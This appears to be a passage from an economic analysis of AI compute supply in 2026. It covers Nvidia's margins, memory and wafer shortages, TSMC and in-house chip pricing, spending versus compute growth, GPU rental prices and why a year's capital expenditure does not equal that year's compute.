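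Kress also said that Nvidia would raise its own prices from the first quarter of fiscal 2028, which begins in early 2027, and that its margin would then settle at 72 to 73 percent. Nvidia's margin can fall even as its chips get more expensive and its profit per chip stays the same. Suppose a product sells for $100 and costs $25 to make. If memory adds $3.50 to the cost and Nvidia raises the price by $3.50, its profit is still $75, but its margin falls to 72.5 percent. The customer pays the extra $3.50, all of which goes to the memory maker.

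If Nvidia kept pricing the B200 at 5.5 times its production cost, each extra dollar of memory cost would raise the price by $5.50. If HBM prices doubled, a $35,000 chip would then cost about $55,000, compared with $38,600 if Nvidia passed on only the extra cost. Nvidia has forecast a lower margin, which suggests it doesn't plan to apply its full markup to the more expensive memory.

### The markup's share of a data centre

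Accelerators are only part of what a cloud company pays for. SemiAnalysis estimates that a one-gigawatt site needs $34 billion of computing equipment, including $22 billion of Nvidia products. Buildings, power and cooling bring the total to about $50 billion. At a gross margin of 75 percent, Nvidia's gross profit is $16.5 billion, or about a third of the site's cost. Its suppliers' gross profit would add perhaps another $3 billion.

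Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the limits of AI scaling, uses the same $22 billion for Nvidia's content and $50 billion for the data centre, but says that Nvidia's margin is only about 25 percent of the data centre's cost. That is $12.5 billion, or a 57 percent margin on Nvidia's content. Subtracting Nvidia's operating expenses explains about half the difference, since it lowers the margin from a third of the data centre's cost to 29 percent. Nesov also points out that Nvidia's margin won't fall to zero, so 25 percent works better as an estimate of what competition could remove. For buyers to save $12.5 billion, Nvidia would have to cut its price from $22 billion to $9.5 billion, leaving a gross margin of about 42 percent.

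In an earlier estimate, Nesov put the avoidable chip margin at 60 percent of the cost of a training system at most. It starts from a large H100 cluster at about $49,000 per chip: $33,800 for the server, $10,200 for networking and $5,000 for land, buildings, cooling and power. It then supposes that 90 percent of the server's price is margin. Three changes turn this upper bound into the figure of one third:

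| Calculation | Markup's share of total cost |
| --- | --- |
| 90% margin on the whole server | 62% |
| Margin lowered to 75% | 52% |
| Buildings, power and cooling raised from 10% to 32% of the total | 39% |
| Margin counted only on Nvidia's content, 65% of computing equipment | 33% |

The largest difference comes from the cost of buildings and power. An allowance of $5,000 per chip looks low, given that buildings and power cost $16 billion for a gigawatt site. A margin of 90 percent is also well above Epoch AI's estimate for the chip alone, let alone for a server that contains other companies' parts. One third is therefore the better estimate for Blackwell, and 60 percent is useful only as an upper limit.

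The share is probably higher for newer systems. Nvidia says its potential revenue per gigawatt has grown from $18 billion with Hopper, the generation of the H100, to $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin. The Rubin figure assumes that the customer also buys processors, networking and other chips from Nvidia. If the rest of the site still costs $28 billion, the total is $68 billion, and a 72 percent margin on Nvidia's $40 billion is 42 percent of that total. If Nvidia's products replace all of the other computing equipment, the total is $56 billion and the share is 51 percent.

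Nvidia has an incentive to give investors a high estimate of how much it could sell, but its plans for a specific site imply a similar figure. It expects each generation of equipment at a 4.25-gigawatt campus in Ohio to bring in $150 billion to $200 billion, or $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt. The campus would hold about 1.5 million GPUs, so Nvidia would receive at least $100,000 for each GPU and the equipment around it. A Rubin system does far more arithmetic per gigawatt than a Blackwell system, so a larger markup share doesn't make each unit of compute more expensive.

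Nvidia's gross profit is a smaller share of cloud companies' total capital spending. Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, were $48.7 billion in the July quarter, or about $195 billion a year at that rate. Kress expected the five largest to spend nearly $800 billion on capital expenditure in 2026. Nvidia's sales are about 24 percent of that, and its gross profit is about 18 percent. The two groups of companies may not match exactly. Some of the remaining spending goes to ordinary servers and to buildings that don't have chips yet. Google and Amazon also buy accelerators they designed themselves, on which Nvidia earns nothing, though design partners such as Broadcom earn a margin.

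## Would lower margins produce more compute?

Nvidia's gross profit makes up about a third of the cost of a Blackwell data centre, so a lower margin would let any single buyer get more compute for the same budget. The industry as a whole would get more chips only if factories had spare capacity.

### Full factories and idle factories

Suppose one company sells accelerators that cost $10,000 each to make. At $60,000 nobody buys them, and every $10,000 off the price raises demand by a million chips a year:

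> price = $60,000 − $10,000 × chips sold (in millions)

If factories can make only 2 million chips a year, the seller can charge $40,000 per chip and still sell every one. If it charges $30,000, buyers want 3 million chips, but factories still make 2 million, so orders for a million chips go unfilled. The buyers who get chips save $20 billion in total, and some may resell their chips for $40,000 or rent them out at rates to match. Even with several competing sellers, buyers would bid the price up to $40,000, so the whole margin in this case comes from scarcity.

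Now suppose factories can make 5 million chips a year. The seller makes the most profit by selling 2.5 million at $35,000 and leaving half the capacity idle. To sell another 100,000 chips, it would have to lower the price to $34,000 for everyone. Revenue would rise by $0.9 billion, but the extra chips would cost $1 billion to make. If a competitor forces the price down to $25,000, buyers take 3.5 million chips, 40 percent more.

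| Factory capacity | Price | Chips buyers want | Chips sold | Gross margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 million | $40,000 | 2 million | 2 million | 75% |
| 2 million | $30,000 | 3 million | 2 million | 67% |
| 5 million | $35,000 | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 71% |
| 5 million | $25,000 | 3.5 million | 3.5 million | 60% |

The two examples start with almost the same margin, 75 and 71 percent, so the amount of unused capacity, rather than the margin, shows whether a price cut would produce more chips. With N3 wafers, HBM and CoWoS packaging all close to fully used at the end of 2026, the industry looks much more like the example with 2 million chips.

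A forecaster who expected the price to fall from $40,000 to $30,000 and divided an $80 billion budget by the new price would predict 2.67 million chips, a third more than the factories can make.

### Where Nvidia's margin comes from

Part of Nvidia's margin is scarcity rent, and another part comes from the market power that its software and networking give it. Customers have written their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and built clusters around its network equipment, so switching to another supplier is expensive. Nvidia can also charge more if its chips do more work than a competitor's.

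Better performance can justify a large markup because it reduces the buildings and power a buyer needs for the same work. A one-gigawatt Blackwell site costs about $28 billion, excluding Nvidia's products. Suppose a competitor sells enough chips to fill such a site for $10 billion, and Nvidia's chips do twice as much work with the same power. Matching one Nvidia site would then take two sites of the competitor's chips, which would cost $76 billion in total. A buyer would therefore pay Nvidia up to $48 billion to fill one site, almost five times the competitor's price for twice the performance.

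Different events would remove each part of the margin:

| Source of the margin | Factories gain spare capacity | Customers can switch software and networks cheaply | A competitor matches the performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scarcity | Shrinks | Stays | Stays |
| Software and networking | Stays | Shrinks | Stays |
| Better performance | Stays | Stays | Shrinks |

None of these events has fully happened, so the evidence is indirect. Nvidia's gross margin has risen only slightly during the shortage, which suggests the company has held back somewhat on raising prices.

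Jensen Huang, who was Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, told Dwarkesh Patel that Nvidia sets a price, keeps to it when demand rises and never sells to the highest bidder. He said it mostly fills orders first come, first served, though it may skip a customer whose data centre isn't ready. If that is accurate, Nvidia charges less than the shortage would allow, as in the second row of the first table. Its prices may still include some scarcity rent, since it could have set them with a shortage in mind.

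The evidence is mixed on how much of Nvidia's margin comes from its software. Dwarkesh Patel argued that CUDA should matter little to Nvidia's largest customers. By his figures, five cloud companies provide about 60 percent of its revenue, and they and the big AI developers can write their own low-level code. Anthropic already runs mostly on TPUs and Trainium. Huang replied that the cloud companies buy most of their Nvidia chips for outside customers, who want hardware that runs everywhere. He also said that Nvidia's engineers often make an AI developer's software two or three times faster. Knowing what different customers pay would help settle this, but Nvidia doesn't publish those prices. If developers who can easily switch pay much less than small firms for the same chip, software is a large part of the margin.

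Huang's own explanation is that Nvidia's systems do more work than any competitor's for the same total cost, including power and buildings. He challenged Google and Amazon to prove otherwise on InferenceMAX, a public benchmark from SemiAnalysis, but neither had taken part by the time of the interview. Their absence is only weak evidence for his claim, since both companies mainly use their chips internally or rent them out and have less need to advertise them. Results for the same AI model on Nvidia's chips and theirs, with the full cost of each system, would be much better evidence.

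While factories are full, the source of the margin makes little difference to the number of chips. Even if the whole margin came from CUDA, removing it would only make the same chips cheaper. The source becomes important once factories have spare capacity. Scarcity rent then shrinks even without more competition, but margins that come from software can keep sales below what the factories could supply.

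### Nvidia's supply commitments

Nvidia has committed to buying far more from its suppliers than it had a year earlier. Its supply commitments were $50.3 billion in October 2025, according to a copy of its financial commentary published by Boardroom Alpha. They rose from $279 billion in July 2026 to $390 billion in October 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. The $540 billion total that Shilov reported also includes commitments to customers.

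Dividing these sums by Nvidia's cost of goods sold shows how far ahead it has ordered:

| End of quarter | Supply commitments | Cost of goods sold in the quarter | Quarters covered at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion | $15.2 billion | 3.3 |
| July 2026 | $279 billion | $24.1 billion | 11.6 |
| October 2026 | $390 billion | $29.2 billion | 13.4 |

In a year, Nvidia's cover grew from less than one year to more than three. Higher memory prices account for some of the increase, and the cover will run out sooner if sales keep growing. Even so, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) quotes Colette Kress, the finance chief and now also interim chief executive, as saying that some of the agreements last until the end of the decade.

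Memory contracts make up most of the total. *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달"* (정, 2026) names Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron as the main suppliers behind the July figure. Securing memory also helps Nvidia get wafers. Dylan Patel says that when Nvidia kept asking for more wafers, TSMC's decision depended partly on whether the rest of the supply chain could keep up. Nvidia had secured the memory and there were enough circuit boards, while Google and Amazon had delays with some of their own chips. TSMC could therefore be fairly confident that Nvidia would turn its wafers into finished products.

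One interpretation of these commitments, Huang's, is that they finance expansion, since suppliers build more when a customer promises to buy the output. Nvidia's agreement with Kinsus, a Taiwanese maker of ABF substrates, fits this interpretation. It was announced in November, and Kinsus plans to expand its capacity for Nvidia by more than 3.5 times. ABF substrates are already a bottleneck, so the new capacity should be useful.

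The other reading is that Nvidia is shutting competitors out. Dwarkesh Patel asked Huang whether a competitor with a good chip could still get the memory and logic to build it, and Huang agreed that Nvidia's commitments are hard for anyone else to match. In his interview with Dylan Patel, Dwarkesh Patel cited a SemiAnalysis forecast that Nvidia will have around 70 percent of N3 capacity by 2027. If AI takes 86 percent of N3 capacity that year, about 16 percent is left for all other AI chip designers combined. Even the Kinsus agreement supports this reading, because the new capacity is "dedicated to NVIDIA".

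The two readings mostly apply to different years. Kinsus expects to start production in the second half of 2027 and have the additional capacity by the third quarter of 2028. Until new factories open, a commitment mainly determines who gets the output of existing ones. The commitment reduces total compute only if Nvidia gets less computing out of the wafers and memory than a competitor would have, or leaves chips unsold, as it did with about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025.

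If demand weakens, binding orders should make Nvidia more willing to sell additional chips. The seller with idle factories stopped at 2.5 million chips because each extra one cost $10,000 to make. If it had already promised to pay for the parts for 3 million, using them would cost nothing extra, and it would earn the most by selling all 3 million at $30,000. But the same commitments can leave competitors without the memory or wafers they would need to force the price down to $25,000.

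Nvidia's position with TSMC also depends on trust. Huang said the two companies have worked together for almost 30 years without a legal contract, and that sometimes one gets the better deal and sometimes the other. His account can be true even though Nvidia's individual orders are binding. Huang was personally responsible for many of Nvidia's supplier relationships, so his departure could make it harder for Nvidia to secure future capacity. There is no sign of this yet. Kress said suppliers fully supported Nvidia, and that TSMC's leaders had visited its offices that week.

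### Why TSMC doesn't charge more

TSMC could charge AI chip designers far more than it does. The logic in a B200 costs Nvidia about $900, so doubling wafer prices would add less than 3 percent to the chip's $35,000 price. Dylan Patel said in March 2026 that TSMC wasn't raising prices, but that he expected memory makers to double or triple theirs again.

TSMC most likely avoids sharp price rises because it cares about orders many years from now. Designers need one to three years to move a chip to Samsung or Intel, but a sharp price rise would give them a reason to start. A supplier that keeps its prices steady during a shortage can also expect more loyalty from customers when demand falls.

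Selling to the highest bidder would also make TSMC more dependent on AI. Dylan Patel believes it prefers to keep wafers for steadier customers. In an auction, AI chip designers would win most of those wafers, leaving TSMC with fewer other customers if AI spending collapsed. TSMC's gross margin is 66 percent, so it is under less pressure to raise prices now. TSMC hasn't explained its pricing in these terms, so this is an inference from how it allocates wafers.

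TSMC's prices are not completely fixed, and there have been industry reports of a 20 percent rise for CoWoS. Packaging costs Nvidia about $1,100 per B200, so the rise would add $220 to the cost of a chip:

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Packaging cost per B200 | $1,100 | $1,320 |
| Manufacturing cost | $6,400 | $6,620 |
| Gross margin at $35,000 | 81.7% | 81.1% |

At 4.5 to 5 million chips a year, an extra $220 per chip would raise Nvidia's annual payments to TSMC by about $1 billion. Hardly any buyer would decide against a $35,000 chip because it cost $220 more, so demand would still exceed supply. In the example with full factories, the vendor charged $30,000, which was $10,000 below the price at which demand equals supply. To close that gap by raising only the price of packaging, TSMC would have to charge about ten times as much.

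The rise would also add few accelerators in the short run. It would make new packaging lines more profitable, but more packaging capacity doesn't help while N3 wafers are scarcer.

### Where the money goes

When a company charges less than the market would bear, somebody else can collect the difference. Take the example with 2 million chips again, and suppose that users value each one at $40,000. If the parts initially cost $10,000 and include no scarcity rent, there is $30,000 of rent per chip to divide:

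| Change | Parts suppliers | Chip vendor | Buyer or reseller | Chips made |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor charges $40,000 | $0 | $30,000 | $0 | 2 million |
| Vendor lowers its price to $30,000 | $0 | $20,000 | $10,000 | 2 million |
| Suppliers then charge $10,000 more | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | 2 million |

The vendor's gross margin falls from 75 percent to 67 percent and then to 33 percent, without adding a single chip.

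Cloud companies have collected some of this money on older chips. Dylan Patel estimates that an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to install and run over five years. At a rent of $2.00 an hour, the owner keeps 30 percent of the revenue. By early 2026, he had seen AI developers agree to pay as much as $2.40 an hour for another two or three years, which leaves the owner with 42 percent. Nvidia got none of the increase because it had sold those chips years earlier.

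A cloud company can only raise a customer's rent when the contract expires. More than 98 percent of CoreWeave's compute is on contracts longer than three years, according to Dylan Patel, so a customer who signed early keeps paying the old rent. That customer then benefits from the shortage, and can earn a higher margin on its AI models or charge its own users less.

Memory suppliers are now taking a larger share of the revenue, which is partly why Nvidia expects a lower margin even as it raises its prices.

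Who receives the money can affect future supply. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the October quarter through dividends and buybacks. That money does not fund new factories, though Nvidia's purchase commitments do help suppliers expand. A memory maker with higher profits can pay for new cleanrooms directly, as Micron is already doing. A cloud company that saves money on chips may order more of them, which adds to the queue. Shifting money from Nvidia to memory makers is therefore more likely to increase future output than giving cloud companies a discount, but in either case little of the effect would arrive before 2028.

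### Do in-house chips avoid the margin?

Google and Amazon can avoid Nvidia's margin by designing their own accelerators, and the savings look very large. Epoch AI estimates how much peak performance a dollar bought in the last quarter of 2025, with the H100 at its 2025 price set to 1:

| Chip | Performance per dollar | Price used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.0 | What customers pay Nvidia |
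| Nvidia GB300 | 2.3 | What customers pay Nvidia |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.4 | What Amazon pays its manufacturing partners |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.9 | What Google pays its manufacturing partners |

The TPU v6e appears to give two and a half times as much performance per dollar as the GB300, a Blackwell Ultra chip, but the last column shows that their prices include different things. The GB300's price includes Nvidia's margin, while the TPU's covers only production costs and the manufacturing partner's margin, because Google didn't sell the chip to anyone. Epoch AI points out that this makes the TPU look cheaper than it would probably be for an outside buyer.

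If Google sold the TPU v6e for 2.5 times what it pays, the TPU's advantage over the GB300 would disappear, even though Google's 60 percent gross margin would still be lower than Nvidia's. If the chips are compared at cost instead, and Nvidia's markup is fourfold, the GB300 would score about 9.3, well above the TPU's 5.9. This comparison is slightly unfair to Google, because the TPU's cost still includes a partner's margin. Neither calculation includes the cost of designing the chips.

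The procurement price shows how much cash Google spends on a TPU, but it understates what the TPU is worth during a shortage. Google has begun to sell TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic. It could have sold each TPU it keeps, so the real cost of keeping one is the price a customer would have paid.

Chips also reach only part of their peak performance in use, and how much depends on their software, memory and network, and on the AI model they run. Huang, who has an obvious interest in the matter, used this argument when he said that claims of cheaper TPUs and Trainiums made no sense to him. Dylan Patel, who has less of an interest, disagrees about Google and says that TPUs are better for it to deploy, but he gave no figures.

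Dwarkesh Patel argued to Huang that if Nvidia earns a 70 percent margin, a customer's own chip can be up to 70 percent worse and still be worth making. Huang questioned how much customers would really save, since they have to pay somebody to help make a custom chip and the margins on those chips are about 65 percent.

His arithmetic works for the numbers he chose. A chip that costs $100 to make sells for $333 at a 70 percent margin and $286 at 65 percent, a saving of 14 percent. But the result is very sensitive to both margins:

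| Nvidia's gross margin | Saving if the partner earns 65% | Saving if the partner earns 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 14% | 40% |
| 75% | 29% | 50% |
| 80% | 43% | 60% |

Nvidia's company-wide margin is closer to 75 percent than to 70, and its margin on a B200 is about 80 percent. Epoch AI says the partners' margins are typically lower than Nvidia's but gives no number here. The 50 percent in the table is only an illustration. Google and Amazon therefore probably save more than Huang suggested but less than the 5.9-to-2.3 ratio implies.

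The saving, however large, doesn't increase the world's supply of chips while factories are full. Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium3 use the same N3 wafers as Nvidia's Rubin, and all three need HBM. Dylan Patel says Google has to install many Nvidia GPUs because it can't get enough TPUs made to fill its data centres. Google would save money on every GPU it replaced with a TPU, but it can't buy the additional TPUs at any price TSMC currently offers.

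The useful measure for total compute is how much arithmetic a chip does per wafer and per gigabyte of HBM. Chiam and colleagues estimate that 109,000 N3 wafers make either 0.7 million Rubins or 1.5 million TPU v7s. If wafers are the scarcest input, moving them from Rubins to TPUs raises total compute only if a Rubin does less than about 2.1 times as much work as a TPU v7. The Rubin estimate could be too low by a factor of two, which would put the threshold close to 1. A TPU could easily be cheaper for Google than a Rubin and still provide less compute per wafer.

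## How much compute has rising spending bought?

Packaging, memory and wafers have all run short at some point since 2023, yet buyers got far more compute per dollar in 2025 than in 2023. Spending on accelerators rose about 16-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, while the compute sold rose about 40-fold. These totals would look the same even if the extra money had bought very little, so they don't confirm the standard formula, even though it seems to fit them very well.

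### Spending and compute from 2023 to 2025

The figures are in constant 2025 dollars and come from Epoch AI's price-performance series. The series covers 24 accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, and its average gives more weight to chips with a larger share of spending. Performance means operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long leaves the score unchanged.

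Multiplying each chip's performance per dollar by the spending on it, and adding up the results, gives the compute sold:

| Quarter | Spending | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | Compute sold (first quarter of 2023 = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q1 2023 | $3.8 billion | 0.92 | 1 |
| Q4 2023 | $15.5 billion | 0.89 | 4 |
| Q2 2024 | $26.9 billion | 0.98 | 8 |
| Q4 2024 | $38.5 billion | 1.29 | 14 |
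| Q2 2025 | $42.9 billion | 1.96 | 24 |
| Q4 2025 | $60.1 billion | 2.32 | 40 |

Performance per dollar grew by 49 percent a year, according to a trend line fitted to all twelve quarters, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives 40 percent a year, because performance per dollar dipped in 2023 before it rose. By the end of 2025, a dollar bought 2.5 times as much performance as in the first quarter, while growth of 49 percent a year would have made it three times as much.

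The growth in compute had different causes in different years. During 2023, spending and compute both quadrupled in nine months, while performance per dollar hardly changed. Blackwell arrived at the end of 2024, and a year later it made up 79 percent of spending. Between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, spending rose 56 percent, but compute rose 2.8-fold because each dollar bought 81 percent more.

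The low procurement prices of Google's and Amazon's chips raise average performance per dollar slightly. In the last quarter of 2025, the TPU v6e and Trainium2 accounted for 5 percent of spending and 11 percent of the compute. Without them, performance per dollar would have been 2.18 instead of 2.32, so the overall result doesn't depend much on how these two chips are priced.

### Growth since 2024

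The compute sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If chip spending grows 70 percent a year, in line with capital expenditure, and performance per dollar grows 49 percent, then compute grows by a factor of 1.7 × 1.49, or about 2.5, which matches the slower rate.

The match is less impressive than it looks, because the 49 percent figure includes the flat period in 2023 and the 2.5-fold figure excludes that year. In the table's underlying data, spending grew 76 percent a year and performance per dollar grew 67 percent a year from the first quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, which implies that compute grew 2.9-fold a year. A forecaster can get annual compute growth anywhere from 2.5-fold to 2.9-fold, depending on the dates and measures used.

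Growth may have slowed further since then. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips ship in volume. By contrast, Epoch AI's *AI chips* page estimates that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled from the second to the third quarter of 2026, to about 2 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips rose by about 65 percent, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful TPUs.

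Peak performance also leaves out memory and the connections between chips, which matter a lot when an AI agent works through a long task. Using a measure that includes them, Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak compute grew 2.6-fold. Buyers who mainly run agents may therefore have got much more for their money than the price-performance series suggests. The 4.6-fold figure doesn't apply to training, which is a different workload.

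### Why the numbers would match anyway

Spending is the number of chips times the price per chip, and compute is the number of chips times the performance per chip. Compute therefore always equals spending times performance per dollar, whether factories are idle or full. Finding that the growth rates of compute, spending and performance per dollar fit together is a check on the data, but it isn't evidence that more spending leads to more chips being made.

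To know what the extra spending bought, we would have to know how much compute buyers would have got if they had spent less. Suppose spending doubles in a year, performance per dollar rises by half and compute triples. Two very different markets could produce those numbers:

| Case | Spending | Performance per dollar | Compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What everyone observes | ×2 | ×1.5 | ×3 |
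| Elastic supply, had spending stayed flat | ×1 | ×1.5 | ×1.5 |
| Fixed supply, had spending stayed flat | ×1 | ×3 | ×3 |

The observed figures are identical in the elastic and fixed markets, but the extra money had a different effect in each. In the elastic market, the second half of the budget paid for half of the compute. In the fixed market, factories would have delivered three times as much compute anyway, and the extra money only kept the price from falling.

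Between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, spending rose 2.7-fold and compute 6.6-fold. If the elasticity of supply were 0.25, the extra spending would account for only a 1.2-fold increase in compute, with earlier investment and better designs accounting for a further factor of 5.4. If elasticity were unlimited, the extra spending would account for a 2.7-fold increase. The true figure is probably somewhere between 1.2 and 2.7.

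Epoch AI uses a single price for most types of chip, which makes the problem worse. Quarterly spending on Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell chip, rose from $7.7 billion to $19.8 billion and later fell to $13.0 billion, while its performance per dollar rose only from 1.72 to 1.76. That gain comes from the inflation adjustment, so the series can't show whether the price reacted to demand.

In the series, the H100's price changes only once a year, which is not often enough to show the effect of a particular shortage.

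Shortages can also be missing from spending data entirely. If a cloud company wants $10 billion of chips but receives only $6 billion worth, sales records show a $6 billion purchase at the normal price. They omit the $4 billion of unmet demand, which a forecaster needs to know about.

### Rents for an unchanged chip

Rents for the H100 are better evidence. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 participants in the rental market every month. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes a price history, in dollars per GPU per hour, that gives the range of the middle half of the prices:

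| Period | One-year contract | On demand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | no figure |
| Q4 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $2.85–3.15 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.20–3.00 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.20–3.00 |
| February 2026 | $1.80–2.35 | sold out |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | sold out |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | sold out |

From early 2023 to October 2025, the midpoint price for a one-year contract fell from $3.05 to $1.70, or about 21 percent a year, as newer chips came out. At that pace it would have fallen to about $1.54 by March 2026, but it rose to $2.35, roughly 50 percent above the trend.

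Demand drove this increase, since the number of H100s was hardly changing. Buyers spent $23 billion on H100s and H200s in the third quarter of 2024, but only $0.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Renters will pay more for an old chip if they can't get enough new ones. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) says most observers had expected rents to drop considerably as Blackwell arrived, because the newer chips do the same work more cheaply.

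Another possible explanation is that older chips became more useful. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, a paper from Ornn, which publishes compute prices, argues that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, extend the useful life of older GPUs. It finds that the cheapest suitable open-weight model completes a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model costs. A company that switches to such a model may be happy to run it on H100s, in which case H100 rents could rise even with plenty of new chips available.

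But rents for newer chips rose too, and by more. The investor Tom Tunguz compared hourly rents for the B200 and the older H200. The gap was only $0.28 in November 2025, when a lot of new supply had reached the market, and it widened to $1.80 after demand picked up in February 2026. If demand had risen only because of new uses for old chips, the gap should have stayed small. Cheap models probably added to demand for H100s, but there was also a general shortage.

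None of this measures the supply elasticity of new accelerators, meaning how many more chips TSMC and Nvidia would have made for a higher price. A higher rent on a fixed stock of old chips shows only how much people wanted compute that spring.

### Queues and sudden demand

In the spring of 2026, demand for GPUs jumped faster than anyone could have built capacity to meet it, which made the period close to a natural experiment on short-run supply. SemiAnalysis attributes the jump to AI agents, video and image generation, and open-weight models. If supply had been elastic over a few months, more GPUs would have appeared on the rental market as rents rose.

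When SemiAnalysis published its account that spring, customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. Half the providers it asked for a small cluster of 64 H100s or H200s were sold out. Some customers paid $14 an hour for a B200 on Amazon's spot market, and some renters divided up their clusters and sublet them. SemiAnalysis arranges rentals and sells price data, so it benefits from interest in the market, but the blanks in its on-demand price list are hard to explain without a shortage.

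Posted prices and the composite index both understated the shortage. Cloud providers usually set a fixed on-demand price and rarely change it, so the first sign of a shortage is that nothing is available. The composite index, which combines several kinds of rental, fell only slightly between October 2025 and March 2026, from $2.84 to $2.80, while the price of one-year contracts rose almost 40 percent.

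Higher prices delayed some new capacity. When memory became more expensive, server makers raised their prices by much more than the extra cost of the parts. According to SemiAnalysis, this cut the expected returns on new clusters, and some operators postponed or abandoned them. Other cloud companies hurried to buy before prices rose again, which made servers even scarcer.

The price-performance series would not include this increase because it covers only the accelerator. An older Epoch AI comparison includes the server by dividing the price of a complete eight-GPU machine by eight. The result is closer to what a cloud company pays per GPU.

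The evidence from the spring therefore suggests that supply barely responded within about six months. But the response over one to three years matters most for forecasts, and some of the capacity that customers ordered that spring would only arrive later in the year.

### Rents after the fall in AI shares

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. Rents for the H100 did not follow them down, at least up to the end of November:

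| Date in 2026 | H100 rent per hour | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early August | $2.69 | Ornn's rental price |
| 7 September | $3.28 | Ornn's rental price |
| 16 October | $2.74 | Completed rentals at smaller cloud companies |
| 12–18 October | $3.53 | Median advertised on-demand price |
| 28 November | $2.95 | Implied rental price |

The September figures come from 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, and the October figures from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The two October prices differ by 29 percent for the same chip in the same week, so differences between rows may be due more to how prices were measured than to the market. Changes within one measure are more reliable than comparisons between measures. The price of completed rentals rose 4.6 percent in the 30 days to mid-October. The implied price rose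 2.1 percent in the week to 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

Among newer chips that week, the H200's price rose 14.7 percent to $6.88 and the B200's rose 4.7 percent to $9.52, while the B300's fell 5.7 percent to $10.85. Ornn's H100 price rose 22 percent in one month in the summer, so a weekly change of 5 percent is well within the usual noise.

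Other reports from the same weeks point to a weaker market. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus, and its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that brokers have seen AI start-ups quietly trying to offload servers they had rented. In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) reports that SpaceX cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11 an hour. The new rent is close to the B300's market price, so SpaceX may just have been charging too much before.

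It is hard to attribute the lower rents to share prices, because more supply would lower rents whatever happened on the stock market. Parekh points out that US curbs on Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips may free up capacity for American developers, and that a lot of other compute came up for rent at the same time. New clusters that customers ordered during the spring shortage should also have been starting up by then.

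Weak revenue is a more plausible link between shares and rents. GPU rents rose in 2026 while the price of using AI models fell sharply, partly because of a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic (Phillips, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, 2026). In November, paid use of large models rose 79 percent in a month, but the average price fell 39 percent and total spending grew only 8 percent (EconoTimes, *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November*, 2026). If customers keep using more compute without paying much more for it, AI companies will find it harder to pay high rents, and investors have good reason to worry about both rents and share prices.

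The surplus had no clear effect on rents by the end of November. It was only a few weeks old, and most large customers have multi-year contracts, so a lasting fall in demand would take time to affect what they pay.

### Why a year's capex is not that year's compute

Even a forecaster who knew the exact price of compute could not convert one year's capital expenditure into that year's compute, because companies pay for power and buildings long before any chips arrive. Google, for example, is paying deposits on gas turbines. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build.

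Suppose a cloud company pays for buildings and power in the first year of a project, buys the computing equipment in the second and switches it on in the third. Each gigawatt costs $16 billion for the site and $34 billion for the equipment, as in SemiAnalysis's estimate for Blackwell. The company starts 1 gigawatt of sites in year 1, 2 gigawatts in year 2 and 4 gigawatts in year 3, and then stops:

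| Year | Sites and power | Computing equipment | Total capex | Capacity switched on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $16 billion | none | $16 billion | none |
| 2 | $32 billion | $34 billion | $66 billion | none |
| 3 | $64 billion | $68 billion | $132 billion | 1 gigawatt |
| 4 | none | $136 billion | $136 billion | 2 gigawatts |
| 5 | none | none | none | 4 gigawatts |

Dividing the $132 billion spent in year 3 by $50 billion per gigawatt gives 2.6 gigawatts, but only 1 gigawatt starts running that year. The same calculation underestimates new compute when the company stops expanding. In year 5, the company spends nothing but gets more new compute than in any other year.

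Over the five years, $350 billion buys 7 gigawatts, exactly as the formula predicts. If spending were steady, the timing wouldn't matter either, because each year's deposits would be about the same size as the deposits coming due. Timing matters now because budgets are growing so fast that payments for future sites are large compared with the cost of the sites that are opening.

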